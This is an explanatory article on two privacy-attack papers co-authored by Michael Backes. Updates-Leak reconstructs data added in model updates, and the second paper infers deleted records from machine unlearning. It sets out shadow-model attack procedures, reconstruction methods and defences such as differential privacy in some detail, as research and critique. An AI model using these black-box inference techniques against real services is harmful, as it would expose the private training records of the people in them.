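# Michael Backes's research on privacy leakage from model updates and machine unlearning

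## Why two versions of a model can reveal more than one

A machine-learning model can leak some of its training data through its answers. Most attacks that exploit this work on one finished model. Two papers that the German computer scientist Michael Backes wrote with colleagues examine models that change. An attacker sends the model the same inputs before and after the change, then compares the answers to try to work out which data made the difference. In the first paper, the owner has trained the model further on new data, and in the second, the owner has removed somebody's record from it.

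Backes was the founding director of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken. According to CISPA, he became director in 2017 and a professor at Saarland University in 2005, and his main fields are the protection of personal data, trustworthy machine learning and software security. In June 2026, CISPA's shareholders ordered an external review of public allegations about the international side of its research (*Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press*). After the results came on 22 September, CISPA announced that it and Backes had "mutually agreed to part ways". *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) reports that the auditors found failings in research security and management but could not confirm that any sensitive knowledge had leaked.

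Backes is a co-author of both papers but first author of neither. *Updates-Leak* (2019), by Ahmed Salem, Apratim Bhattacharya, Backes, Mario Fritz and Yang Zhang, studied the addition of data and appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2020. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) studied deletion and appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2021. It lists Min Chen and Zhikun Zhang first, with a note that they contributed equally, followed by Tianhao Wang, Backes, Mathias Humbert and Yang Zhang.

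### What an outsider sees

Both papers concern classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed set of labels. Given a photograph, a classifier with three labels might return 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for horse. This list of probabilities, which always sums to 1, is the posterior for that photograph. The largest probability gives the predicted label, but the smaller ones also carry information. If the same photograph gets 0.07 for horse the next day, the model has changed, even though it still predicts cat.

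An attacker with black-box access can send inputs to the model and read the posteriors, but can't see the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Commercial prediction services often work this way, with the owner keeping the model on its own servers and selling the answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a customer can query such a service at any time and store every answer, so comparing this month's model with last month's requires no special access.

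Owners update deployed models as new data arrives. Retraining from scratch often takes too much computation, so they train the current model further on the new records, which Salem and colleagues call the updating set. Owners also have to remove data, because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, and California and Canada have comparable laws. Chen and colleagues illustrate the demand by citing nearly 3.2 million requests to Google Search over five years to delist web addresses.

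Deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Chen and colleagues interpret the right to erasure as also covering the record's influence on the model, and machine unlearning removes both the record and its influence. The surest method, called exact unlearning, is to train a new model from scratch on everything except the deleted record, which is slow when the model is large. Whatever the method, unlearning results in two models, the original and the unlearned one, and an attacker may have answers from both.

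### A salary that two averages give away

Some invented figures show how much a pair of answers can add. A firm publishes the mean salary of 100 employees, which is 50,000. One employee then has her record deleted, and the firm publishes the mean of the other 99, which is 49,500. Anyone can turn the means back into totals and subtract:

100 × 50,000 − 99 × 49,500 = 5,000,000 − 4,900,500 = 99,500

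That is exactly her salary. Neither mean reveals it alone, since a mean of 50,000 is compatible with almost any salary for any one person. Her salary can be calculated only because she had her record deleted and a new mean was then released.

The trick is also easy to spoil. If two people leave between the releases, the subtraction gives only the sum of their salaries. If the firm rounds both means to the nearest hundred, each may be off by up to 50, and multiplication can increase the error in the recovered salary to as much as 9,950. And a reader who does not know who left cannot tell whose salary it is. All three problems have counterparts in attacks on models.

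Anyone can work backwards from a mean to a missing salary because a mean treats every salary alike. A neural network has no such equation to solve for a missing record. One extra record slightly changes many parameters at once, by amounts that depend on the rest of the data and the order in which training goes through it. Retraining also usually starts from new random numbers, so even two networks trained on identical data will give slightly different outputs. An attacker therefore has to learn from examples how a change in the data affects the outputs. The target model doesn't provide such examples because its owner doesn't announce which records were added or removed.

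### Shadow models

The attacker can create examples with known answers by training a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on their own data. Salem and colleagues use this approach to attack model updates.

1. The attacker sets aside a fixed group of inputs, the probing set, and trains a shadow model on part of the remaining local data. The shadow has the same architecture as the target, meaning the same arrangement of layers.
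2. The attacker updates the shadow with a small batch of other records, for instance a single picture of a truck.
3. The attacker sends the probing set to the shadow before and after the update and subtracts one set of posteriors from the other. The result is the posterior difference.
4. Next to it the attacker notes what went into the update: "truck". The attacker then returns to the shadow as it was before the update and repeats the exercise with another batch. Salem and colleagues did this 10,000 times.
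5. The differences and the notes together make a training set for a second model, the attack model, which learns to get from a difference to the right note.
6. Finally the attacker sends the same probing set to the real target before and after its update, and feeds the difference to the attack model.

For deletion, Chen and colleagues reverse the procedure. The attacker trains a shadow original model, deletes one record from its training data, trains a shadow unlearned model on the rest, and queries both models with the deleted record. Many such deletions supply the positive examples for training the attack model. The attacker gets an equal number of negative examples by querying the same pairs of models with records that neither was trained on. These are needed because posteriors can shift between two versions even for records that nobody deleted, and the attack model must learn which shifts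 are typical of a deletion.

The method's weakness is that the attack model is trained only on the outputs of shadow models, so its performance is limited by how closely they resemble the target model.

### Membership, reconstruction and overfitting

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has the record, and the harm comes from learning that it was used. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model trained on clinical records to find the right drug dose for a disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was used to train that model learns that the patient has the disease.

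Reconstruction recovers the content of records that the attacker does not hold. Working out the figure 99,500 from two means is reconstruction, while checking whether a salary already known to be 99,500 was among the hundred is membership inference. A rough reconstruction does not prove membership. Chen and colleagues object that a recovered image may only resemble the true one, and that there is no agreed measure of how close the resemblance must be to count as proof.

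Ordinary membership inference queries one model and relies on the fact that trained models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. The size of this difference depends largely on overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Suppose a model labels 100 percent of its training images correctly but only 75 percent of new ones. It has partly memorised the training images, and may give them posteriors of 0.99 where comparable new images get 0.70. A cut-off at 0.90 would then separate members from non-members fairly well. If another model scores 86 percent on training images and 85 percent on new ones, members and non-members get much the same posteriors, so no cut-off can reliably separate them.

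To measure such attacks, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. If an attack gives three members the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-members 0.6 and 0.2, the member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because the AUC is an average over all pairs, it can hide a serious leak. An attack that identifies one member in a hundred with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.505.

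A second version of the model helps an attacker most when the first leaks little. Chen and colleagues tried the ordinary attack on a decision tree, which classifies records through a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree had generalised well to new data, and the attack's AUC was close to 0.5. With answers from both the original and the unlearned tree, the AUC rose to 0.89, probably because the attacker could compare each record with itself. A posterior of 0.90 from one model is ambiguous, because the record may have been in the training data or may just be easy to classify. If the posterior drops to 0.80 after the owner retrains, easiness can't explain the change, since the record is as easy as it was before.

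### Differential privacy

If one record can shift the outputs enough to betray itself, an obvious remedy is to limit the shift. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change a training procedure's output. It requires an element of chance, usually random noise that the owner adds during training. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in a single record, and let S be any set of possible outputs. A procedure M meets the limit ε (epsilon) if

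Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller epsilon means a stricter limit. At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that has a 10 percent chance of appearing without a person's record has at most about an 11 percent chance with it. An attacker can therefore learn little about whether the record was included, however they analyze the output.

In the salary example, suppose the firm caps every salary at 200,000 before averaging. One person can then move the mean of 100 salaries by at most 2,000, and adding random noise with a typical size of 2,000 (drawn from a Laplace distribution) gives ε = 1. The published mean is off by about 4 percent, which many readers could accept. But the eavesdropper has to multiply by 100, which turns an error of 2,000 into one of 200,000, far more than the 99,500 they were looking for. Applying differential privacy to a model usually lowers its accuracy.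 Chen and colleagues found it to be one of the effective defences against their attack.

### What both attacks assume

Both attacks need black-box access to the two versions of the model and a local dataset for training shadow models. Both papers describe the black-box setting as the hardest for an attacker. That is fair in that the model's parameters are hidden, but the basic set-up is otherwise generous to the attacker, who sees full posteriors in the main experiments, while a real service might return only a label.

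To test whether an owner has deleted a particular record, the attacker must have sent that record to the original model while that model was still online. Someone who becomes interested in the record only after its deletion has no earlier answer to compare. The attack on updates is less demanding because its probing set is a random sample, which the attacker can choose before knowing anything about the new data.

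Salem and colleagues first assume that the attacker knows the target model's architecture and has a local dataset from the same distribution as the target's training data, meaning roughly the same kind of records in the same proportions. They argue that an attacker could find out the architecture with existing techniques for stealing a model's settings, and they later relax both assumptions. Chen and colleagues test shadow data from the same distribution and from a different one.

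The changes studied are small. Salem and colleagues add at most 100 records at a time, all of them new to the model, and call this "a simplified setting and a step towards real-world setting". Chen and colleagues mostly study original and unlearned models that differ by exactly one record, though they also test deletions in groups. An owner who releases a month of additions and deletions as one new version gives the attacker a harder problem, because the effect of each record is mixed with the effects of the others.

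## Updates-Leak: recovering the data used to update a model

Salem and colleagues built four attacks that use only the posterior difference. When the owner has added a single record, one attack infers its label and another tries to rebuild the record. For updates of up to 100 records, one estimates the mix of labels and another tries to rebuild the whole updating set. In his doctoral thesis under Backes, *Adversarial Inference and Manipulation of Machine Learning Models*, Salem (2022) reports that he had the idea and ran the experiments, that he and Yang Zhang designed the attacks, and that Backes, Bhattacharya and Fritz supported the design.

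### From two sets of answers to 64 numbers

In the main experiments, the probing set holds 100 records. With ten classes, each answer contains ten probabilities, so the posterior difference, written δ, is a list of 1,000 numbers.

The encoder, a small neural network with two layers, compresses δ to 128 numbers and then to 64. A second network, the decoder, turns these 64 numbers into the attacker's guess. Training the two networks together determines what the 64 numbers represent. All four attacks share the encoder's design, but each needs a decoder suited to its output.

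For each dataset, Updates-Leak tests the trained attack on 1,000 updated versions of the target model. All 1,000 started from the same trained target, so the scores average over different updates but not over independently trained models. Each update was a single pass over the new records.

Two of the datasets are standard image collections. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as boats, horses and aeroplanes. The third, Insta-NY, comes from the check-ins of Instagram users in New York. Each of its 19,215 records describes a place and lists how many check-ins it had in each of the 168 hours of the week. The classifier predicts which of eight categories the place belongs to. Even a perfect reconstruction of these records would therefore reveal a place's weekly check-in pattern, not any individual's movements.

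### One new record

Label inference was correct in 96% of cases on CIFAR-10, 97% on Insta-NY and 68% on MNIST. Guessing would be correct about 10% of the time on the two image datasets and 29% on Insta-NY, whose categories differ in size. The attack probably works so well because training on one image of a truck shifts the model's predictions on many other inputs slightly towards "truck", and 100 probes are enough to detect the pattern. Accuracy may be lower on MNIST because the classifier already recognises nearly every digit, so an update changes it little.

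To reconstruct the record itself, the attacker needs a network that can turn a few numbers into a plausible image, and takes it from an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained to copy their input. The first compresses an image into a short code, and the second rebuilds the image from that code. The attacker trains an autoencoder on shadow data, discards the first network, and connects the second to the attack's encoder, with one extra layer to make the sizes match. The attacker then trains the combined network on the 10,000 shadow updates.

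Salem and colleagues measure the attack's error as mean squared error, the average squared gap between the true and guessed values. The error was 0.014 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on Insta-NY. The complete autoencoder takes the true record as its input, so its error represents the best result the attack could achieve. That error was 0.0043 on CIFAR-10, 0.51 on Insta-NY and 0.042 on MNIST. Salem and colleagues call their attack's performance comparable, which overstates the result on CIFAR-10, where its error is more than three times the autoencoder's.

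Their main baseline is a random shadow record with the same label as the true one. They report gains over it of 107.1 percent on CIFAR-10, 114.7 percent on Insta-NY and 22 percent on MNIST. These gains are relative to the attack's error, so the CIFAR-10 figure means that the baseline's error is about 2.1 times the attack's, or roughly 0.029 against 0.014.

An attacker can beat that baseline without recovering anything specific to the record. The expected squared difference between two records drawn at random from a class is exactly twice that between one record and the class average. An attacker who inferred the label and submitted the average image for that label would therefore show a gain of about 100 percent. The gains on CIFAR-10 and Insta-NY are only slightly above this, and the gain on MNIST is far below it, so the error figures alone give little evidence of a leak beyond the label.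 Some individual detail probably does leak, though, since a random selection of the MNIST reconstructions shows digits with much the same rotation and shape as the originals.

### Updates of up to 100 records

With many new records, the attacker can still ask what share of the update each label makes up. The decoder returns a list of estimated shares, and the authors compare it with the true list by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two are identical:

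KL = Σᵢ q̂ᵢ log(q̂ᵢ / qᵢ)

Here q̂ᵢ is the estimated share of label i and qᵢ is the true share. For updates of 100 CIFAR-10 images, the average divergence was 0.00384. The baseline, which used the label mix of another random sample of 100 images, had a divergence 2.5 times as high.

The number is small in large part because Updates-Leak draws the records in its updating sets uniformly, so every set has roughly the same mix as the whole collection, with about ten images of each CIFAR-10 class. An attacker who never queried the model could guess 10 percent for each class and come close. With n records and k labels, the expected divergence is about (k − 1)/2n between a random sample and the true proportions, and about (k − 1)/n between two random samples, so the uninformed guess beats the baseline by a factor of about 2. The attack beat the baseline by a factor of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, 2 on MNIST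 and 7.9 on Insta-NY, so only the Insta-NY result is clearly impressive.

The attack's success at identifying the most frequent label is better evidence, because a prediction that spreads the labels evenly doesn't favour any of them. The attack identified that label correctly for 29 percent of the CIFAR-10 updates, almost three times the baseline's rate, and did 1.5 times better than the baseline on MNIST. Salem and colleagues did not test updates with a very uneven mix of labels, such as a hospital adding a month of flu cases, where a leak might harm the owner most.

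Reconstructing all 100 records is harder because an autoencoder's decoder returns a single image. Updates-Leak therefore uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of a generator that makes images from random noise and a discriminator that scores how likely an image is to be real. Each trains against the other. The generator also receives the encoder's 64 numbers, which tie its images to a particular update and make the GAN "conditional".

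An ordinary conditional GAN tends to collapse to a few outputs. The discriminator scores images one at a time, so a generator that has arrived at one convincing horse can return it for every noise input and still score well. Nothing penalises the missing boats. The authors' variant, the Conditional Best of Many GAN (CBM-GAN), adds a penalty of that kind, which they call the "best match" loss:

L_BM = Σ_{x ∈ D_update} min_{x̂ ∼ G} ‖x̂ − x‖² + Σ_{x̂} log D(x̂)

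In this formula, x is a true record from the shadow update, x̂ is an image from the generator G, and D(x̂) is the discriminator's score for that image. The first sum adds up the squared distance from each true record to the closest generated image. If the generator produces only horses, every boat in the update adds a large distance, and generating a boat would bring the sum down. Only the closest image counts, so the generator can make any record from any noise input. The second sum adds up the discriminator's scores, which are higher for more realistic images. Training should make the first sum small and the second large, so a loss to be minimised would need a minus sign where the paper has a plus.

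The trained generator can produce unlimited images, but the attacker cannot tell which are close to the true records. For each update of 100 records, the authors generated 20,000 images and grouped them with K-means. This algorithm places K centres among the images, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With K set to 100, the attacker keeps the image nearest each centre. To score the attack, the authors paired the 100 chosen images one-to-one with the 100 true records in the way that minimised the total error.

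| Dataset | Error of the closest generated image, before clustering | Error after clustering | Gain over clustered shadow data | Gain over class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0283 | 0.036 | 20% | 60.1% |
| MNIST | 0.043 | 0.051 | 22% | 5.5% |
| Insta-NY | 0.60 | 0.64 | 25% | 14% |

A real attacker could not achieve the errors in the first column, because picking the closest image requires the true records. The clustered baseline runs K-means on the attacker's own shadow data and ignores the target model, so a gain of 20 to 25 percent over it suggests that the posterior difference adds useful information. The class average is a stronger baseline on MNIST, where its error is about 0.054 and the attack's is about 0.051. This is because handwritten sevens look much alike, while an average of many boats doesn't look much like any one boat.

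The generated CIFAR-10 images were blurry. For one photograph of an aeroplane, the five closest generated images all showed a blue background and a smudged plane. Salem and colleagues attribute the blur to the complexity of the photographs and the attacker's limited access. They also point out that the MNIST output contains differently shaped versions of the same digit, which a class average would not. But Chen and colleagues object that a similar generated image doesn't establish whether a particular photograph was in the update.

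### When the attacker knows less

Updates-Leak also tests the attacks with less help for the attacker, first by replacing the New York shadow data with check-ins from Los Angeles. Label inference fell from 0.97 to 0.89. Reconstruction error rose from 0.68 to 1.1 for single records and from 0.64 to 0.73 for updates of 100 places. The 0.73 is 10 percent better than the clustered baseline but about the same as the New York class average.

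A mismatch in architecture had less effect. When the shadow model had one fewer hidden layer than the target model and half as many neurons in the others, the performance of every attack on Insta-NY fell by less than 2 percent. But both models were small networks of the same basic type, and "Updates-Leak" mentions similar results for other architectures without giving figures.

The attacker may also not know how many records the owner added. An attack trained on 100-record updates estimated the label mix of 10-record updates about as well as before, but one trained on 10-record updates did much worse on 100-record updates. For reconstruction, Backes and his coauthors trained on both sizes and chose the number of clusters, K, using the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the images cluster. This gave the correct K every time, and the error rose by at most 5.6 percent. But the only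 options were 10 and 100, and choosing between them is much easier than estimating an unknown number.

Using 10 probing inputs instead of 100 reduced the performance of label inference on CIFAR-10 by 9 percent and that of single-record reconstruction by 71 percent. Increasing the number to 1,000 or 10,000 improved performance by at most 3.5 percent. A limit on queries would therefore have to be very tight to stop an attacker. On Insta-NY, the label-mix attack improved by 25.4 percent when the model's owner made ten passes over the new data instead of two.

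Updates-Leak tests only updates of up to 100 records, all of them new. Its experiments don't cover an owner who mixes old records with new ones or adds thousands at a time. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues later studied larger and repeated updates.

As a defence, Salem and colleagues tried adding random noise to the posteriors. The model's owner has to add it to every answer because the owner doesn't know which queries are probes. The noise reduced the accuracy of label inference on CIFAR-10 by 17 percent, but multi-record reconstruction stayed stable, perhaps because CBM-GAN already trains with noise in its input. Salem and colleagues do not state how much noise they added or how much it degraded the model's ordinary predictions. They also proposed differential privacy but did not test it.

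### Scores among ten attacks

Backes and Zhang returned to the subject with two other researchers in *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review that proposed a definition of data reconstruction and compared ten attacks on images. Both had also worked on Updates-Leak, so the review isn't an independent check, though its scores for that attack were unfavorable.

Under their definition, a reconstruction algorithm takes a target model and some stated extra knowledge, and returns a dataset of the same size as the one it is trying to recover. If the model has changed, the dataset to recover is the data that directly caused the change. The attacker may generate extra records and select among them, but may not use the true data to do so. The K-means step in Updates-Leak meets this condition, but picking the generated image closest to each true record would not.

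The review sorts ten attacks by whether the training data change, whether the attacker can see inside the model, and what data the attacker holds. Updates-Leak is the only one that works on changing data with only black-box access, and the review lists it as needing data from the same distribution as the target's. The other attack on changing data, Deep-Leakage, requires the gradients, the values used to adjust the model's parameters during training.

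Wen and colleagues use two kinds of score. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the reconstructed set with the true set as a whole, by way of the features that a standard image network extracts from each. Lower is better. The second kind measures the distance from each reconstructed image to the nearest true one, and adds a figure for coverage:

α = (number of true records that are nearest to at least one reconstruction) / (number of true records)

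Without coverage, an attack could do well by returning 100 copies of one good likeness.

The main test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 20,000 faces and then, for Updates-Leak, updated them with 100 more. Depending on the size of the original training set, Updates-Leak had an FID between 192 and 312 and ranked fourth to sixth among the ten attacks. With 20,000 faces it scored 260, compared with 85 for the best attack, PLGMI, and 383 for Deep-Leakage. These scores aren't fully comparable, because PLGMI needs access to the model's internals, and FID tends to be higher for small sets of images, which puts Updates-Leak at a disadvantage because it returns only 100.

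The low coverage is more worrying. When each of the 100 reconstructed faces was matched to its nearest true face by squared error, the matches covered only 4 to 14 of the 100 true faces. Random matching would have covered about 63. Blur may partly explain this, since smooth images tend to be closest to the same few smooth photographs. Even so, CBM-GAN was designed to cover every record in the update, and it seems to have largely failed on these faces.

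On CIFAR-10, with the standard image network VGG16 as the target, the review's error ranged from 0.056 to 0.110, compared with 0.036 in the original study. The review's scoring is more lenient, because it compares each reconstruction with its nearest true image, even if several share the same one. But its attacker also knew less about the target's data, which came from five of the ten classes while the shadow data came from the other five. An attacker might therefore have had to reconstruct aeroplanes without having trained on any. The two teams may also have scaled their pixel values differently.

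Wen and colleagues also tested differential privacy as a defence, which the original study had left open. For the model trained on 1,000 faces, the defence raised the FID of Updates-Leak from 192 to 329, so the reconstructions got worse. For the model trained on 20,000, it lowered the FID from 260 to 177, so they got better. The defence has no clear reason to help an attacker, and the improvement probably arose because scores based on 100 images vary a good deal between runs. If so, neither result is strong evidence of how well differential privacy protects an update.

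## How deleting a record can expose it

An attacker who watches an owner add data tries to learn what the new records contain. For deletions, Chen and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether a record the attacker already has was in the original model's training data but not in the unlearned model's. If so, the attacker learns that the owner once used the record and has since removed it.

### What exact unlearning leaves open

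Retraining from scratch seems to protect a deleted record, since the new model is not trained on it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a definition. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many models, some more likely than others. A procedure achieves unlearning if training with the record and then removing it gives the same distribution of models as training without it from the start. Anyone who sees only the unlearned model therefore can't tell whether the record was ever in the training data.

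But the definition covers only the final model. The original model learned from the record, and an attacker who stored its outputs still has them. In the salary example, the subtraction worked precisely because the second mean contained no trace of the departed employee. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, call this weakness "well-known". Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, blame the definition itself. They argue that requiring outputs to match those of a perfectly retrained model doesn't limit what the outputs reveal, as a definition of privacy must.

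For some models, an attacker with black-box access before and after a deletion can recover the whole deleted record. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) shows this for nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each input the label of the most similar training record.

### A record already in hand

The attack by Chen and colleagues requires the record and the model's answer to it from before the deletion. They reason that if the record gets the same answer twice in a row, no unlearning has happened and the attacker can stop. A different answer shows only that the owner has changed the model, possibly to delete someone else's record.

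Chen and colleagues explain why their attack is not a variant of Updates-Leak. They argue that a reconstructed image's resemblance to a record doesn't prove the record was in the training data, that people could not judge thousands of such resemblances by eye, and that the pretrained autoencoder may bias the reconstruction. They also consider membership inference finer-grained than label inference and arguably the bigger threat. However, Updates-Leak can reveal something about data the attacker has never seen.

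### Combining two posteriors

The experiments split each dataset into a target half and a shadow half. From each half, Chen and colleagues trained 20 original models on 5,000 records apiece, then retrained each model 100 times, leaving out a different record each time. The results average over 20 target models, whereas Updates-Leak used one per dataset. In a test on a decision tree, an attacker with five shadow original models did about as well as one with 100, and the number of deletions per model hardly mattered.

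The attack model is a binary classifier that labels a record as "deleted" or "never a member". The attacker must first combine the two posteriors, and Backes and his co-authors compare five ways to do this. For example, a photograph of a cat might get (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, dog and horse before the deletion and (0.55, 0.30, 0.15) after it.

| Method | Input to the attack model |
|---|---|
| Direct concatenation | (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0.55, 0.30, 0.15) |
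| Direct difference | (0.15, −0.10, −0.05) |
| Euclidean distance | √(0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.19 |
| Sorted concatenation and sorted difference | As above, with the labels in order of the original posterior |

Sorting changes nothing here because the original posterior already runs from high to low. But if a photograph of a dog goes from (0.10, 0.70, 0.20) to (0.15, 0.55, 0.30), its direct difference is (−0.05, 0.15, −0.10), which looks like a new pattern. Its sorted difference is (0.15, −0.10, −0.05), the same as the cat's. With sorting, the attack model has one pattern to learn instead of one for each label. Sorting improved the attack in most of the paper's comparisons.

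Concatenation works better on overfitted models, and difference works better on models that generalise well. One overfitted target, the large image network ResNet50, scored 97.5 percent on its CIFAR-10 training images and 59.2 percent on new ones. Against it, sorted concatenation reached an AUC of 0.719 and sorted difference reached 0.597. The level of the original posterior is informative on an overfitted model, but subtraction discards it, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.84 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.40 both give 0.15.

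The order reversed for a logistic regression (a simple model that weighs and adds up its inputs) trained on the Insta-NY check-ins. Sorted difference reached 0.983 and sorted concatenation only 0.574. Concatenation in principle contains everything the difference does, but the attack model in this comparison was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each test one number at a time, which makes subtraction hard to learn.

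Against the same target, an attack model that was itself a logistic regression scored 0.568 with sorted differences and 0.969 with the distance alone. A logistic regression should do well on differences if deletions consistently push the answers in one direction. The low score suggests that deletions pushed the answers in both directions, and that the attack detected them by the size of the change.

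### Measuring the privacy lost

Chen and colleagues also wanted to know how much worse off a person is for having asked for deletion, so they compared their attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model. Let bᵢ be 1 if record i was a member and 0 if not. Let uᵢ be the new attack's confidence that it was a member, and mᵢ the ordinary attack's confidence. The authors define two measures:

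DegCount = (1/n) Σᵢ [bᵢ · 1(uᵢ > mᵢ) + (1 − bᵢ) · 1(uᵢ < mᵢ)]

DegRate = (1/n) Σᵢ [bᵢ(uᵢ − mᵢ) + (1 − bᵢ)(mᵢ − uᵢ)]

The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. DegCount (degradation count) is thus the share of records for which the new attack is closer to the truth, and DegRate (degradation rate) is the average distance it moves towards the truth. Three invented records show the arithmetic:

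| Record | Truth | Ordinary attack (m) | New attack (u) | Movement towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deleted member | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| B | Deleted member | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| C | Never a member | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 |

The new attack does better on two of the three, so DegCount is 0.67. DegRate is (0.30 − 0.10 + 0.20)/3, or about 0.13.

In the experiments on tabular data, the highest DegCount was 0.94 and the highest DegRate was 0.40. DegCount needs careful interpretation because two attacks that both guess blindly would score about 0.5 on a balanced test. It also counts a rise from 0.500 to 0.501 as much as a larger one.

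### Overfitting and the type of model

The tabular data included Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, and US Accident, which records the severity of traffic accidents. The table lists nine of the 15 combinations of data and model for which Chen and colleagues report overfitting. DenseNet and ResNet50 are both large image networks.

| Data and target model | Overfitting | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, new attack |
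|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 0.019 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| US Accident, decision tree | 0.021 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| MNIST, small image network | 0.003 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.004 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| US Accident, neural network | 0.026 | 0.493 | 0.513 |
| Insta-NY, neural network | 0.255 | 0.553 | 0.619 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 0.383 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
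| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.465 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The authors conclude that their attack's performance is "relatively independent of the overfitting level", which is true across all the models together. The two US Accident models overfit about equally, yet the attack scores 0.929 on the tree and 0.513 on the neural network.

The paper's main warning, that deletion exposes records even in models that generalise well, rests on decision trees, random forests and logistic regression. None of the neural networks in the experiments support it. The attack is close to guessing on the three networks that overfit least and improves steadily across the three that overfit most. The 2020 preprint by Chen and colleagues adds a small CIFAR-10 network that fits the same pattern, with overfitting of 0.036 and an AUC of 0.507. These seven networks were trained on different data, so they can't isolate the effect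 of overfitting.

Chen and colleagues suggest that trees leak most because removing one record can visibly change their structure. A change in the posterior of a single leaf, one of the end points into which a tree sorts its inputs, may be enough. Their trees had at most ten leaves, and every input in a leaf gets the same posterior, which is the mix of labels among the training records there. Suppose a leaf holds 500 records, 400 of them with the predicted label. Deleting one of the 400 moves the posterior from 0.8000 to 399/499, or 0.7996. If the tree keeps its structure, the posteriors in the other leaves don't change.

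An attacker then only has to check whether the answer changed. It always changes for the deleted record, and it changes for an outsider only if the outsider lands in the same leaf, which happens one time in ten if the leaves are equally full. That gives an AUC of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and somewhat less if the leaves are uneven. The reported AUCs for trees range from 0.882 to 0.941. If this is what happened, the attack identified the leaf rather than the record, and about one outsider in ten would look deleted too. Rounding the posteriors to two decimals would usually hide such a small change, but the paper includes no test of rounding.

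Neural networks lack this stability, and the random differences between two trainings probably hide the effect of a single record unless the network has memorised it. The Adult network may also have had little to leak, since its accuracy on new people was 76.3 percent, roughly what it would get by always predicting the lower income.

### When the shadow models do not match

The attack still worked well when the shadow data came from a different source than the target's data. When Chen and colleagues trained shadow trees on New York check-ins and attacked trees trained on Los Angeles check-ins, the AUC fell from 0.944 to 0.931. For DenseNet, replacing the target's CIFAR-10 data with images from another collection, STL10, lowered the AUC from 0.881 to 0.813.

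Oddly, an attack using DenseNet shadow models reached an AUC of 0.847 against ResNet50, while one using shadow models with the correct ResNet50 architecture reached only 0.719. The paper treats the results as a whole as evidence that the attack transfers, but doesn't explain why the wrong architecture did better.

### Several changes at once

In practice, a model owner may process many deletion requests between two of the attacker's queries. Chen and colleagues tested this on Insta-NY with up to 250 other deletions in between. The attack's AUC fell as the number of deletions grew, because the other deletions also shift the target record's posterior. For logistic regression, the AUC stayed at 0.84 or above with fewer than ten intermediate models.

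Owners can also save up deletion requests and retrain once. Deleting ten of 5,000 records (0.2 percent) together lowered the attack's AUC for logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842. The preprint reported a smaller drop for ten records, from 0.983 to 0.914, with a random forest as the attack model. Batching therefore gives some protection, and its only drawback is the delay.

Backes and his coauthors consider 0.2 percent a generous allowance for deletions, since the 3.2 million delisting requests to Google must be a smaller share of all the addresses it indexes. But those requests average about 1,750 a day, while 0.2 percent of the 5,000 training records used in the experiments is only ten. Because the experiments kept the training set at that size, they can't show whether the attack depends on the share of records deleted or on their number. If the number matters, users of a large service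 would be much better protected than the ten-record deletions suggest.

When ten new records were added and ten old ones deleted, the AUC was 0.940. The authors call this a slight drop from 0.972, but 0.972 is their figure for a single deletion. The AUC for ten deletions was 0.842, so the additions would seem to have helped the attacker. There is no obvious reason why they should, so the difference more likely reflects variation between runs or in the set-up.

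Deletion also made the retained records a little less private. The attack distinguished records used to train both models from records used to train neither with an AUC below 0.6, slightly better than the ordinary attack. But Cohen and colleagues later constructed tasks in which deletions expose almost all of the retained data.

### Retraining only part of a model

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to avoid retraining the whole model for every deletion request. The owner divides the data into separate shards and trains one sub-model on each, so each record influences only one sub-model. The owner answers queries by combining the sub-models' outputs, for instance by a vote or an average. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the sub-model trained on it. The owner also divides each shard into slices, trains the sub-model on them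 in turn, and saves its state before each new slice, so that retraining can start from the last state saved before the record was used.

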